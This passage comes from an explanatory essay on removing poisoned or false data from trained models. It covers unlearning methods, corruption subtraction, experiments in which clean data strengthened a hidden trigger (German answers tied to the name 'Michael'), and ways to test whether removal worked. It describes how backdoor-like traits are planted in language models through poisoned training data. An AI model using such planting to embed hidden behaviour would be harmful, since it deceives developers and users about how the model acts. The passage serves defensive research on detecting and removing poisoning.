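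The program takes one ascent step with this gradient, resets the weights most closely tied to the forget set, and trains the model again on the remaining data. In a small image test with 100 poisoned examples, it corrected the fault well even when the developer had identified only ten of them. In a language model that had learned biographies of made-up authors, it successfully removed 1% of the authors. It could also remove 5% or 10%, but the model then became worse at other things.

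*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) assumes none of the training data is still available. The developer collects a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption, uses them to estimate how the corruption changed the weights, and subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated the effect of added patterns and recovered much of the accuracy models had lost because of wrong labels. Subtracting the change is similar to dividing out a false report's likelihood ratio, but the developer has to estimate the ratio from similar examples and know roughly what kind of corruption to imitate.

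### Whether correct data works as a retraction

Adding correct data would be simpler than removing the poison. An agent that uses likelihood ratios can recover from a false report this way, because enough honest reports outweigh it. The evidence for neural networks is mixed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reviews earlier studies in which clean data weakened the poison, made no difference, or limited the bad behaviour to inputs that resembled the poisoned examples. Its own experiments add cases in which clean data made the poison work.

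In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps had no such effect.

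The same pattern appeared with more obviously false data. A classifier of handwritten digits learned from data in which some digits had an added mark and a wrong label. It then applied the wrong label to 9.8% of marked digits of other kinds. When the training data also included unmarked, correctly labelled examples of the kinds that had been mislabelled, the figure rose to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and a model that links German with lists of numbers shows nothing unusual in conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait. That leaves the name as the explanation, and a name can turn up in any conversation. The predicted strength of the trait when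 the trigger is present is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training is biased against linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. General instruction data likewise produced no German answers in the experiment.

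A careful statistician would draw the same conclusion about the name from the same data. The clean lists are true, but they don't contradict the poisoned ones, because they cover only cases where Michael is absent. In the terms used for fair streams, they are not the negation of the error. A real retraction would pair the trigger with the correct response. These experiments don't show that such a retraction would fail, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't write one.

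These experiments mostly used small models and poisoned data made for the purpose. With enough poisoned examples, one model learned the trait without any clean data. Even so, the results are evidence against testing suspect data on its own, because the same examples can look harmless in one training set and cause harm in another.

### Judging whether the removal worked

Measuring how much false data still influences a trained model requires comparing it, as in the medical example, with a model that never received that data. Researchers can train this comparison model because they planted the false data themselves and know what to leave out. They need more than one because training runs differ by chance. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. A developer who has found only some of the false data can't train the comparison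 model. The closest substitute is to plant harmless false examples in a test version of the system, remove them with the same method, and compare the result with a version that was never trained on them.

Many tests check only whether the model still gives the answers in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues point out that a lower score is not always better, because a model retrained without that set might still get some of the answers right from other data. A low score can also be misleading, because rewording a question, asking it in another language, or training the model a little further has often brought back supposedly forgotten answers.

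A model may also keep what it inferred from the removed data. Yoon and colleagues give the example of removing "Paris is the capital of France" from a model that still places the Eiffel Tower in the capital. In another of their examples, a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use. If the model can no longer reproduce those solutions but is still better at mathematics than a model trained without them, the solutions are still influencing it.

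For the hospital's model, the test should therefore include questions about what the result was, whether the patient needs treatment, and whether the relatives should be tested. The model might no longer report a positive result but still recommend testing the relatives more often than models that never saw the record do, which would mean the false observation is still affecting its advice.
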